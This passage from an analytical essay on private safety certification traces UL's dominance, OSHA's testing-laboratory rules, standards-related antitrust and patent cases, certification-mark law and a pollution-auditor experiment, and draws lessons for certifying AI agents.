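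OSHA proposed new rules in March 1984 and held hearings that autumn, but had not finished the rules when MET sued again in 1987. Judge Joseph Young ordered the agency to finish them within 120 days. OSHA published the final rule in April 1988, fourteen years after MET first applied.

UL does not seem to have caused most of this delay. Its representative told the 1984 hearing, "We don't want to be singled out, named. Take it out." Factory Mutual said that many other laboratories could do the work. Only a contractors' association objected to removing the names, arguing that the existing system worked well and the public knew the labels. OSHA had also put off using the 1973 procedure partly because of its cost. A dominant mark can apparently last for years, even if its owner doesn't resist a change, because an agency has little reason to spend money on replacing it.

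The 1988 rule let any qualified company become a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory. A company had to be able to test the relevant products, inspect factories and monitor the use of its mark. It also had to be independent of manufacturers and of employers that use the equipment, and to handle complaints fairly. OSHA explains that each laboratory grants its own mark for the standards it is approved to use, many of which are UL's. The rule therefore left UL in control of the text of its standards but let rivals test against them. Rivals can test against AIUC-1 only if AIUC agrees.

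OSHA's economic analysis, a rare source on the market before competition, estimated that laboratories earned $70 million to $100 million a year from testing that OSHA's rules affected. UL received $50 million of that, Factory Mutual $5 million and other independent laboratories $5 million to $10 million, while laboratories affiliated with manufacturers earned the rest. Testing fees were such a small part of a product's cost that even a large increase would probably not have driven manufacturers away. OSHA concluded that laboratories had little incentive to contain their costs.

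Waiting for testing also cost manufacturers money by delaying their income. Suppose the maker of a power drill expects to earn $40,000 a month from it and pays $5,000 for testing. A three-month wait delays $120,000 in income, so a laboratory that was two months faster would be worth far more to this maker than one that tested for free.

OSHA found that the existing system, in which UL had a near-monopoly, had produced safe equipment, although it cited no accident figures. According to the agency, the near-monopoly had made testing slow and possibly expensive.

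### How OSHA fitted the rule to UL's practice

The 1988 rule recognised UL and Factory Mutual for five years without requiring them to apply. OSHA feared that employers would otherwise be unable to buy approved equipment while it reviewed the two laboratories. But the exemption gave them an advantage over new competitors. According to Compliance Engineering Magazine, UL's competitor MET could certify to only a few dozen standards, and only from its Baltimore site, and it waited months or years for permission to add more. UL could use any standard and opened new laboratories in Asia and Washington State.

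UL also gave its clients a growing part in the testing. OSHA's *Underwriters Laboratories Incorporated*, the 1995 notice that renewed UL's recognition, describes three such programmes:

- Under the Client Test Data Program, a manufacturer tested its own products and sent UL the results. UL first checked the manufacturer's laboratory and compared results, then repeated some tests at times the manufacturer did not know in advance.
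- Under COMPASS, an experienced manufacturer could make a minor change, such as using another supplier's switch, and keep using the mark while UL reviewed the paperwork.
- Under the Total Certification Program, a manufacturer tested a product and judged whether it complied, while UL audited the process and authorised the mark.

MET expected UL's exemption to end in July 1993. Days before it was due to expire, OSHA extended it until the agency decided on UL's application, and set no deadline for that decision. MET sued for a third time in January 1994. UL joined the case and argued that OSHA had no authority to correct unfair competition.

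OSHA's lawyers argued that UL would not misuse its exemption because it cared about its reputation. Strausz's model of an honest monopoly certifier uses much the same reasoning. MET asked why the agency didn't also trust MET's concern for its own reputation. OSHA's lead auditor had privately told the agency that UL's client programmes appeared to go beyond its rules. In February 1995, in *MET Laboratories, Inc. v. Reich*, Judge Young ordered OSHA to complete its review quickly.

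OSHA could hardly stop programmes that affected billions of dollars' worth of products. Five weeks later it published *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Clarification of the Types of Programs and Procedures* (1995), which interpreted the 1988 rule as allowing what UL was already doing. OSHA said the independence requirement applied to the analysis and the final decision, not to every test. It set out nine acceptable procedures, several of which let a laboratory rely on a manufacturer's own tests or evaluations, but it still prohibited manufacturers from certifying their own products.

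OSHA said its interpretation had been implicit in the rule from the beginning, and some of the procedures were more than thirty years old. Compliance Engineering Magazine thought OSHA had changed the rules because UL could not comply with them. The timing supports the magazine's view, and the case shows how hard it is for a regulator to enforce a rule against a certifier that most of an industry depends on. But the new interpretation applied equally to MET and every other recognised laboratory, and nobody had shown that UL's programmes endangered anyone.

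The conditions for relying on a manufacturer's test data were also fairly strict. A laboratory first had to witness the manufacturer's tests and duplicate them at its own facility for a trial period. After that, it had to visit the manufacturer every year and retest random samples. OSHA did not allow manufacturers' test data for equipment used in hazardous locations, such as places with explosive gases, because many of those tests were complex and involved subjective analysis. By that reasoning, developers' own results would be a poor basis for certifying AI agents, since the results depend so much on which attacks the tester chooses and how it scores the answers.

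### Price, delay and market share after 1988

By 1995, more than ten laboratories could certify at least some products for American workplaces. Compliance Engineering Magazine reported that manufacturers could get several quotes, that costs had fallen and that waiting times were much shorter. It gave no figures for costs or waiting times, and its article celebrates the man who brought the lawsuits, but its report fits what OSHA had predicted. MET's certification staff had grown from one person to 25 by 1992.

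UL nevertheless kept at least 80 percent of the market for certifying finished electrical products and well over 90 percent of the market for components, so rivals' right to compete did not quickly end its dominance. These shares are not comparable with OSHA's earlier estimate, which covered only testing that its rules affected and also counted manufacturers' laboratories.

Component approvals help explain UL's dominance. A laboratory that certifies a toaster also has to be satisfied with its switch, and OSHA allows it to accept another laboratory's approval of the switch but doesn't require it to. Suppose 80 percent of appliance makers use UL, and UL prefers switches it has approved. If a switch maker sells to two randomly chosen appliance makers, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one uses UL. With three, the chance exceeds 99 percent. Almost every switch maker would therefore choose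 UL, even if another laboratory charged less.

UL Solutions seems well aware of this. It warned investors in its 2024 prospectus that demand could fall if it had to accept other certifiers' results instead of doing its own tests. A regulator that wanted more competition between AI certifiers could require them to accept each other's results, but would then have to ensure that even the least careful certifier's results were good enough for everyone to rely on.

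The recognition process also slowed new competitors. *OSHA's Accreditation Process Needs Reexamination* (2012), by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that OSHA had taken one to five years to decide 13 recently approved applications. Twelve of the 29 applications still waiting had been under review for more than five years, longer than the approval itself would last. Although careful review of laboratories protects the public, delays this long mostly benefit the laboratories already in the market.

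Even so, competitors have kept entering the market. In March 2026 OSHA allowed Bay Area Compliance Laboratories to certify to three more UL standards, according to PolicyRisk's *BACL Gains More Power for Safety Product Certifications* (2026). However, UL Solutions reports that about 99 percent of its 500 largest customers from each of the previous four years still bought something from it in 2023. This suggests strong loyalty, but a customer that moved nearly all its testing elsewhere would still count as retained.

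Nobody appears to have compared fires or injuries before and after the 1988 rule, so the effect of competition on safety is unknown. Such a comparison would be difficult because smoke alarms, wiring codes and products changed over the same years. OSHA expected safety to stay the same because it would check each laboratory. Manufacturers could look for a more lenient laboratory, as in Lerner and Tirole's model. That laboratory might apply UL's standards less carefully, but it would probably use the same standards, which limited how much manufacturers could gain.

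### The split between standards and certification

In 2012, the nonprofit Underwriters Laboratories transferred its testing and certification to a for-profit company. In 2021 it moved its standards work and its shares in that company to a second nonprofit, UL Standards & Engagement. The original organisation, now called UL Research Institutes, still does safety research and is the second nonprofit's sole member. The for-profit company took the name UL Solutions in 2022.

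UL Solutions went public in April 2024 at $28 a share. The standards nonprofit, UL Standards & Engagement, sold all the shares and reported net proceeds of $1.03 billion for 19.4 percent of its stake (UL Standards & Engagement, 2024). The nonprofit sold another 20 million shares that September at $49 and offered 12.5 million more in December 2025 at $78. UL Solutions (2025) said the December offering would leave the nonprofit with 62.5 percent of the stock and 94.3 percent of the votes.

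UL Solutions owns the UL mark, and the nonprofit owns the library of standards. The nonprofits may use the mark without paying royalties, while UL Solutions pays for its own and its customers' access to the standards. That access cost it $21 million in 2023, less than one percent of its $2.7 billion revenue. At the December 2025 sale price, the nonprofit's remaining shares were worth about $9.8 billion. A one percent rise in the company's value would therefore add about $98 million to the value of those shares, equal to nearly five years of access fees.

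The nonprofit that writes the standards thus has a large financial interest in how much certification UL Solutions sells. It would gain from standards that need frequent independent testing, and from laws that make such testing compulsory. UL Solutions warns its investors of the opposite risk, that the nonprofit might publish a standard that forces the company's customers to redesign their products, and that those customers might take their business elsewhere. Since the nonprofit holds most of the votes, other shareholders would struggle to stop it.

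This arrangement is more reassuring than having one company own both the text and the mark, but it may not last. The nonprofit's special shares carry ten votes each until April 2031 at the latest, and three more sales as large as the one in December 2025 would leave it with less than half the stock. It could also sell control privately, and UL Solutions warns that a new owner might then have trouble keeping access to the standards. The two organisations are also not fully separate. At the time of the 2025 sale, four of the company's directors also sat on the board of at least one of the nonprofits.

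UL Solutions sells advisory services and software as well as certification. According to its prospectus, about 70 percent of its largest accounts bought from both sides of the business in 2023. An international standard for product certifiers, ISO 17065, prohibits them from designing, making or maintaining what they certify. In the prospectus, UL Solutions says it uses separate teams and other safeguards, but that accreditors interpret the requirements differently. It warns that it could lose accreditations or have to sell part of its business if they found a conflict.

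Shareholder ownership is too recent to show whether it has changed how strictly UL tests. The company launched UL 3115, its AI mark based on document review, after its shares began trading, but one new service isn't enough evidence that investors wanted lighter tests. In its 2024 prospectus, UL Solutions lists damage to its reputation as the first risk. But it also sells labels that carry its mark, so it has the same reason as an owner paid per-unit royalties to keep popular products certified.

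### The Federal Pacific circuit breakers

The worst known failure involving UL's mark happened while UL was a nonprofit. Federal Pacific Electric sold Stab-Lok circuit breakers for millions of American homes between the 1950s and the 1980s. A breaker is supposed to cut the current before an overloaded circuit's wires overheat. Reliance Electric bought the company in 1979 and disclosed in 1980 that Federal Pacific had obtained UL listings by deception.

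The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for product hazards, found that some of Federal Pacific's circuit breakers failed UL's calibration tests. It closed its investigation in 1983 without deciding whether the breakers were dangerous, because gathering enough evidence would have cost several million dollars. In 2002 a New Jersey court found that Federal Pacific had knowingly sold breakers that had not been tested to meet the UL standards shown on their labels. Jesse Aronstein, an engineer who spent years testing the breakers, later helped estimate that they contributed to about 2,800 fires and 13 deaths a year. The estimate is rough because it depends on how often an overload causes a fire when the breaker is faulty.

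Many of these breakers would have failed an honest test, so UL's written requirements were not the problem. UL did not detect the deception for years, and the deception was revealed only because the company changed owners. A manufacturer that runs its own tests has more opportunities to falsify them, which is a good reason for the surprise retests in UL's later client programmes.

The affair did not end UL's dominance either, as its 1995 market share shows. Buyers may have reasonably seen UL as a victim of the fraud, and inspectors had few other certification marks to rely on. UL therefore lost little future business, even after a failure that affected millions of homes. In Strausz's model, the risk of losing such business keeps a certifier honest.

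### Hoverboards and electric bicycles

Hoverboards (self-balancing electric scooters) became popular in late 2015, and some of their batteries caught fire. UL had a set of requirements for them, UL 2272, by early February 2016. It began as an outline, like UL 3115, and UL turned it into a consensus standard later that year.

The CPSC gave UL 2272 much of its force. In February 2016, it announced that consumers in 24 states had reported 52 hoverboard fires in eleven weeks. It warned sellers that it would treat hoverboards that did not meet UL 2272 as potentially defective. It could then have them seized at the border or recalled. In July, ten companies recalled about 500,000 hoverboards.

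These measures probably prevented fires, but it is hard to say how many UL 2272 alone prevented, because airlines also banned hoverboards, large retailers stopped selling some models, and demand fell. Older and uncertified hoverboards also stayed in people's homes. In March 2017, one caught fire in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and killed two girls.

UL published UL 2849, its standard for the electrical systems of electric bicycles, in January 2020. It covers the battery, motor system and charger together, because a battery that is safe with one charger may overheat with another. The standard was voluntary, and many sellers of cheap e-bikes ignored it. Despite UL's fame, they did not pay for testing, probably because no electrical inspector had to approve their bikes before sale.

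Since September 2023, New York City has required e-bikes sold there to be certified to UL 2849, other powered devices such as scooters to UL 2272, and separately sold batteries to UL 2271. Any accredited laboratory may do the testing, so the law supports UL's standards without giving UL Solutions a monopoly on certificates. The city's fire department has counted fires from lithium-ion batteries since 2019, and most have been in e-bikes and scooters.

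| Year | Fires | Deaths | Deaths per 100 fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 104 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 2022 | 220 | 6 | 2.7 |
| 2023 | 268 | 18 | 6.7 |
| 2024 | 277 | 6 | 2.2 |

Deaths fell by two thirds in the first full year of the law, but the number of fires rose slightly. If certification were the main cause of the drop in deaths, one would expect fewer fires, because a better battery should catch fire less often. Deaths per fire depend more on where the battery burns and how quickly people get out, and in 2024 more of the fires happened outdoors and fewer inside buildings. The city had been telling people not to charge batteries near their front doors, and fire inspectors had been visiting e-bike shops. The city also banned the sale of batteries rebuilt from used cells.

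The year 2023 was also unusually deadly. One fire at a Manhattan e-bike shop killed four people that June, before the certification rule took effect. Deaths in 2024 were the same as in 2022, so some of the apparent improvement may be a return to a more typical number.

Certification may still have helped. Fires more than doubled in both 2021 and 2022, then rose by 22 percent in 2023 and 3 percent in 2024. If the number of e-bikes kept growing, each one may have become less likely to catch fire. But the slowdown began before the law took effect, and the law did not remove the uncertified e-bikes people already owned. To measure certification's effect, the fire department would need to record whether each burnt battery was certified, and someone would have to estimate how many certified and uncertified batteries were in use.

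## Court cases over private standards

MET's lawsuits against OSHA forced a regulator to let other laboratories compete with UL. Other lawsuits targeted the organisations and companies that controlled the standards. The court records can be unusually informative because the parties had to hand over internal documents and testify under oath. But people sue only over conduct they notice and can afford to challenge, so the cases provide little evidence of how common such conduct is.

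### Using a standard to exclude rivals

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company* (1961) concerned a seal of approval that the American Gas Association gave to gas burners that passed its tests. Radiant Burners, which made a ceramic burner for heating houses, applied twice and never got the seal. It alleged that its competitors influenced the tests and that gas utilities in the association refused to supply gas to unapproved burners, which shut the company out of the market.

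Lower courts dismissed the suit because the company had not shown harm to the public at large. The Supreme Court reinstated it under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law that prohibits agreements that restrain trade. The Court ruled before a trial, so the case doesn't establish that anyone rigged the tests, but it shows how a voluntary seal can become compulsory if companies that control something essential require it. Large cloud providers could do the same to AI developers by agreeing not to host uncertified agents.

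In ASME v. Hydrolevel (1982), the people who misused a standard held official positions in the organisation that owned it. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit, publishes a boiler code that 46 states had adopted. The code required a device that cuts off the fuel when a boiler's water runs low, to prevent an explosion. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel sold a version with a time delay, and in 1971 it won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

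A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982), he and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking ASME about such devices. ASME passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted a reply that in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe. ASME sent the reply on its own stationery, signed by an employee, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product.

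The Court held, by six votes to three, that ASME was liable even if the men had acted only to benefit themselves or their employers. It reasoned that ASME was in the best position to prevent such abuse. If ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have a reason to supervise its volunteers as little as possible. The case later settled for $4.75 million.

An official-looking interpretation of the code was enough to harm Hydrolevel, without any change to the code itself. AI safety standards leave even more to interpretation, such as whether a filter is adequate or a human reviews enough of an agent's decisions. The subcommittee's chairman also worked for Hartford Steam Boiler, an insurer that Hydrolevel sued and that settled. He was not an impartial judge of Hydrolevel's device, even though insurers have good reason to want safe boilers.

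Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, the model code on which UL's dominance partly depended. Almost all electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through buildings, was made of steel, and Indian Head wanted the code to also allow plastic. An expert panel first rejected the proposal, then approved it in December 1979 after more fact-finding and field demonstrations, according to the appeals court's opinion (*Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation*, OpenJurist). The proposal then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting of the National Fire Protection Association, which owns the code.

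Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. Allied, the largest producer of steel conduit, recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife. The companies spent more than $100,000 on membership and travel, or at least $435 per recruit. At the meeting, their organisers used walkie-talkies to tell people when to vote. The meeting rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. Without the recruits, the proposal would have passed by 390 to 164, assuming all of them voted against it.

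The jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and at least partly believed that plastic conduit was unsafe. That belief had some scientific basis, since burning plastic might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise building. But the jury also found that Allied had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples to $11.4 million. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Allied's liability, ruling that an association's rules cannot protect members who abuse them if the rules don't guard against bias.

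Allied argued that it was only trying to influence the state and local governments that adopt the code. US antitrust law generally protects lobbying, even by companies that want to harm their competitors. The Court refused to extend that protection to a private vote. But the damages covered only the harm the code did in the market by itself, not the larger harm from governments adopting it. The owner of a safety standard may therefore face less liability for excluding a rival when the exclusion takes effect through legislation.

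### When one company makes the decision alone

All three cases involved an agreement between separate parties, which Section 1 covers. A company that owns a standard outright can reject a rival or rewrite a requirement without agreeing with anyone. The rival would then have to rely mainly on Section 2, which prohibits monopolisation. It would have to prove that the owner had monopoly power and had gained or kept it by harming competition rather than by offering something better.

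A company-owned standard is in some ways easier to defend in court than one that competitors write together, even though outsiders have less say in it. Nobody can pack its meetings with friendly voters, because the owner doesn't have to hold a vote. But the owner's contracts with other companies can still violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. AIUC's agreements with auditors, insurers and the AICPA are lawful on their face, but an agreement among them to boycott a rival mark would probably be illegal.

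Another danger is that companies may write the rules for whoever tests their products. *Understanding “Balance” Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations* (Contreras, 2019) describes a 2018 lawsuit by NSS Labs, a tester of cybersecurity products, against the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization. Most of the organization's members were cybersecurity companies, and only a few were testing firms. NSS Labs alleged that members had designed a standard that disadvantaged certain testers, then refused to deal with testers that did not follow it. Whether or not the allegations were true, AI developers would have a similar incentive if they controlled the standard for their own evaluators.

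Under a 2004 US law, courts must weigh the benefits of a standards organisation's work before ruling that it violates antitrust law. To qualify for this treatment, an organisation needs openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. The Justice Department argued that the malware organisation might not be balanced enough. A company that writes its standard alone would probably not qualify.

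Balance is hard to achieve in practice. Contreras writes that ASTM, a large American standards organisation, limits the voting power of producers on its formal committees. But smaller working groups, whose members come mostly from industry, do much of the detailed drafting, and consumer groups often lack the time or money to take part. Knowing the size of AIUC's consortium is therefore not very useful without knowing who drafts the requirements and whether AIUC can overrule them.

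### Patents and FRAND terms

A standard-essential patent covers a method that a standard requires. Standards organisations often ask holders of these patents to promise to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. Americans often shorten this to RAND. The promise normally names no price, so the parties negotiate one, and a court may have to decide if they can't agree.

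Rambus, which designs computer memory and licenses its patents, joined the industry's standards body, JEDEC, in 1992. JEDEC was choosing the features of a new kind of memory chip. Rambus attended its last JEDEC meeting in December 1995 and formally left in June 1996, saying that its licence terms might not match those of standards bodies. From 1999 it told chip makers that two JEDEC standards used its inventions and that they needed licences. By the time the dispute reached the appeals court, 90 percent of this type of memory being produced followed those standards.

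The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found in 2006 that Rambus had deceived JEDEC by hiding patents, patent applications and plans for further claims. The commission capped Rambus's royalties at 0.25 percent of sales for one standard and 0.5 percent for the other, with both caps falling to zero after three years. The appeals court in Washington overturned this decision in 2008. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reproduces the court's opinion.

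According to the FTC, if Rambus had been honest, JEDEC would either have chosen other technology or demanded a RAND promise before choosing Rambus's. The FTC could not say which was more likely. The court accepted that the deception harmed competition if it kept JEDEC from choosing other technology. But with a RAND promise, Rambus would have had the same monopoly and only charged less, and in the court's view deception that merely raises a lawful monopolist's price does not violate antitrust law. The judges also doubted that Rambus had broken JEDEC's disclosure rules, which were vague. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2009.

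The case shows why a patent holder gains by staying silent before a standard is final, when the committee can still easily choose something else. It also shows how little antitrust law helps a committee that failed to get a clear promise. If a single company owned both a safety standard and patents on the methods it requires, there might be no committee to ask for a FRAND promise, so large buyers or a government would have to ask for one before relying on the standard.

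### The dispute over patent holdup

Mark Lemley and Carl Shapiro set out the main theory of patent holdup in *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking* (2007). Holdup occurs when a patent holder charges more because its customers have already committed to a technology. The threat is strongest when the patent covers a minor feature of a complex product, because a court order can stop sales of the whole product.

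Suppose a patented method is worth $2 more per device than the best free alternative. Before a manufacturer commits to either, it would pay at most $2 per device for the patent, and two equally skilled negotiators would settle on about $1. If switching after the factory is running would cost another $15 per device, the manufacturer would then pay up to $17, and the negotiators would settle on $8.50. Royalty stacking makes this worse, because ten companies that hold such patents and negotiate separately could ask for $85 in total, compared with $10 before the commitment.

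In a dispute over patents on Wi-Fi and video standards, Motorola's first offer would have cost Microsoft more than $4 billion a year by Microsoft's estimate. In 2013 a federal judge set fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) royalties that came to about $1.8 million a year. Microsoft never paid the larger amount, so the case is better evidence of what patent holders demand than of what they receive.

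In *An Empirical Examination of Patent Holdup* (2015), Alexander Galetovic, Stephen Haber and Ross Levine used prices to test whether holdup slows innovation. If it did, products that use many standard-essential patents should improve slowly for their price. Instead, the quality-adjusted prices of phones, computers and similar products fell faster than those of almost anything else over 16 years. A 2006 Supreme Court decision, eBay v. MercExchange, made it harder for patent holders to get court orders that stop sales. Innovation in these industries did not speed up relative to others afterwards, though it should have if holdup had been slowing it.

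This is fairly strong evidence that holdup has not severely harmed consumer electronics. It is weaker evidence against moderate overcharging, because phones got cheaper partly through better chips, and their prices might have fallen even faster with lower royalties. Electronics companies also hold patents they can use against each other and negotiate with the same partners for years. A small company that needs one patented safety device has much less to bargain with.

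### SawStop's patented safety brake

Stephen Gass, a physicist and patent attorney, invented a safety brake for table saws in 1999. When the saw detects contact with skin, it slams a block of aluminium into the blade and drops the blade below the table almost instantly. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reports that most manufacturers refused to license the brake. They thought it was too expensive and feared being liable if it failed. Gass then founded SawStop to make saws himself.

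In April 2003, Gass and others associated with the company asked the CPSC to require such protection on all table saws, according to the CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). The agency proposed a rule in 2017 and a revised version in 2023. Under the 2017 proposal, a blade could cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe approaching it at one metre per second. The proposal allowed any technology that met this limit, but rivals feared that they could not meet it without infringing SawStop's patents.

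SawStop gave them some reason for that fear. Bosch had developed a saw that used airbag technology to drop the blade. SawStop complained to the U.S. International Trade Commission (2016), which can block imports that infringe patents. The commission asked how a ban would affect public health and whether SawStop alone could meet the demand for safer saws. In January 2017, the commission's *Issuance of a Limited Exclusion Order and a Cease and Desist Order* (2017) nevertheless barred imports of certain Bosch products.

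Woodshop News' *SawStop offers patent as CPSC considers rule* quotes the objection that, under a mandate, SawStop could charge any price or refuse to license at all. SawStop responded in February 2024 by promising to let everyone use one important patent from the day a rule took effect, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule* (2024). In May, SawStop sued Felder, a saw maker whose safety system CPSC staff had identified as a potential competitor. CPSC commissioners Feldman and Dziak (2024), in *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop’s Intention to Act as a “Gatekeeper”*, pointed out that SawStop owned more than 100 patents and had offered only one.

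Under his leadership, the agency announced in August 2025 that it was abandoning the rule. In September the FTC called for the rule's removal, saying it burdened competition. The agency formally withdrew the rule on 29 September (Federal Register, 2025), so any new attempt would have to start with a new proposal. In a January 2026 list of achievements, the CPSC (2026) claimed to have "prevented a would-be table saw monopoly".

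The National Consumers League objected that the rule did not favor any one technology and that people would keep losing fingers if fear of a monopoly blocked it. In Adams's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*, the group estimates that blades cause 54,850 injuries a year, including 4,000 amputations, and says the technology prevents 70 to 90 percent of these injuries. On those figures, fitting it to every saw would prevent roughly 38,000 to 49,000 injuries a year. The benefit would come slowly because old saws stay in use for a long time. Manufacturers also warned that cheap saws would disappear.

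SawStop's patents gave it a reason to make the official standard stricter, whereas many of the other incentives for private owners favor laxer standards. The patents also helped pay for a device that prevents severe injuries, but they gave opponents their best argument against requiring it. A FRAND promise covering every patent needed to comply would have weakened that argument considerably while still letting SawStop earn royalties.

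An AI developer could get into the same position by patenting a method for containing dangerous agents and then asking a government to require that level of containment. Regulators might reject its proposal because they didn't trust the developer, even if the proposal was the best one available.

### Copyright in standards that become law

Charging people to read a standard becomes awkward once a law requires them to follow it. Public.Resource.Org, an American nonprofit that publishes legal documents, put many such standards online for free. ASTM, the National Fire Protection Association and a society of heating and cooling engineers sued it for copyright infringement.

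In September 2023, the appeals court in Washington ruled that posting standards without charge is fair use if the law incorporates them. It did not decide whether such standards lose their copyright altogether. The standards organisations argued that lost sales would leave them unable to pay for new standards. But Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for about 15 years, and the organisations had produced no economic analysis showing harm to their market.

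The EU's highest court reached a similar practical result in March 2024, in another case that Public.Resource.Org brought. The case concerned harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A product that follows them is presumed to comply with the corresponding EU law. The court held that these standards form part of EU law and that the public interest required the Commission to release the four in dispute, most of them on toy safety. It did not rule on whether copyright protects them. The decision matters for AI because the EU's AI Act also relies on harmonised standards.

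Later disputes have tested how far these rulings extend. In October 2024, a federal court in Pennsylvania refused to order UpCodes, which runs a website of building codes, to take down ASTM standards while ASTM's lawsuit continued. The court thought UpCodes' fair use defence would probably succeed even though UpCodes is a business. ASTM appealed. In late 2024, ISO and IEC sued to challenge the European Commission's release of harmonised standards based on their texts.

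These rulings would cost the owner of an AI safety mark little if it didn't depend on selling the standard's text. AIUC already publishes its standard for free. If a law required compliance with AIUC-1, anyone could probably post the text, but a rival still could not issue an AIUC-1 certificate or demand AIUC's unpublished test attacks. Developers might therefore be able to read all of the law's requirements without knowing how AIUC would test for them. None of these cases settles whether a government may make a secret private test compulsory.

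### The rules for certification marks

US trademark law has a special set of rules for certification marks, in section 1064(5) of title 15 of the US Code. Someone whom a mark harms can ask for its registration to be cancelled on any of four grounds:

- The owner does not control how others use the mark, or cannot legitimately do so.
- The owner produces or markets goods or services that carry the mark.
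- The owner lets others use the mark for purposes other than certification.
- The owner discriminates by refusing to certify a product that meets the standard.

The FTC can also ask for cancellation on these grounds. An AI developer could therefore lose the registration of its certification mark by putting the mark on its own agents. The EU is stricter and bars a company from registering an EU certification mark if it supplies the kind of goods or services the mark certifies. An agent developer could not own such a mark for agents in the EU, even if it certified only its competitors' products.

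The American rule is easier to avoid. A company can register a name as an ordinary trademark for its testing services, and the four grounds would not apply. The rule also covers only one conflict of interest, which is selling the products one certifies. AIUC sells no agents, so the rule would not stop it from coaching clients or earning insurance commissions.

Jeanne Fromer, a law professor, argues in *The Unregulated Certification Mark(et)* (2017) that weak oversight undermines even the rules that apply. The US trademark office lets owners of certification marks submit vague standards. An owner can then reject one applicant and accept a similar one, and the rejected company will struggle to prove that it met the standard. An owner with a clear standard can redefine it to exclude a particular company, and nobody reviews the change. Fromer proposes fair procedures for writing standards and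 deciding applications, with antitrust law as a backstop.

Her argument applies strongly to AI marks. AIUC revises its standard every quarter for good reasons, but a less scrupulous owner could hide an exclusionary change among dozens of useful ones. Cancellation is also an odd remedy for a dominant safety mark, because it would weaken the owner's rights in a mark that thousands of buyers might depend on, without replacing the owner or improving the tests.

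### What an AI developer could do with its own mark

Suppose a large developer sells AI agents and also owns the dominant safety mark for them, registered as a certification mark in the United States. Tessel, the invented company whose agent handles refunds, competes with this developer. The table gives the likely legal position, although real cases would depend on their facts.

| What the developer does | Most relevant US rule | Likely position |
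|---|---|---|
| Puts the mark on its own agents | Certification-mark law | Grounds for cancellation |
| Rejects Tessel's agent although it meets the standard | Certification-mark law, monopolisation | Grounds for cancellation; damages if Tessel proves harm to competition |
| Rewrites the standard to suit its own agents | Monopolisation | Hard to challenge if the change has a plausible safety reason |
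| Agrees with cloud providers to shut out uncertified agents | Sherman Act, Section 1 | Serious risk, as in Radiant Burners |
| Lobbies Congress to require the mark | Protection for lobbying | Generally lawful |
| Triples its certification fee | Monopolisation | Generally lawful if it gained its monopoly lawfully |
| Drops a costly test that its own agents fail | No clear prohibition | Probably lawful if it doesn't mislead buyers |

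The rules are strictest when the developer excludes a competitor and weakest when it lowers the standard for everyone. If the developer drops a test, Tessel saves money too, so it has no reason to sue. When the HDMI Forum refused AMD's open-source driver, AMD was angry and could publicise the refusal. When a safety test is dropped, there may be nobody who knows about it and wants to complain. This is one reason court records probably understate laxity more than exclusion.

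People hurt by a product sometimes sue the owner of a mark it carries. In Hanberry v. Hearst (1969), a woman said she had slipped because her new shoes were dangerously smooth. Hearst's magazine Good Housekeeping had advertised the shoes and given them its seal, which told readers that the magazine had satisfied itself about the product. A California appeals court let her sue Hearst for negligent misrepresentation, although Hearst had neither made nor sold the shoes.

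The threat of such lawsuits gives the owner of a standard a reason to test carefully, particularly if it makes broad promises about safety. But the plaintiff in the Hearst case still had to prove that Hearst was careless and that she had relied on the seal. Someone whose data leaks from a shop's AI agent may never have seen the agent's certificate, which would make the same claim much harder to bring.

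## Experiments and natural experiments on who pays the certifier

Court records show little about how certifiers behave when nobody sues. Researchers have studied this by repeating certifiers' measurements, or by comparing their findings before and after a change in who paid them or how many competitors they had. These studies cover factory pollution, bonds, working conditions and car exhausts, but not AI.

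### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the yearly environmental audits of 473 factories, most of them textile plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 the state had required such plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the regulator. On paper the rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their licences every two years and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike them off for a false report. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. A proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, but plants typically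 paid about 24,000 ($480). At that price, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new arrangement, which ran through 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
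- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

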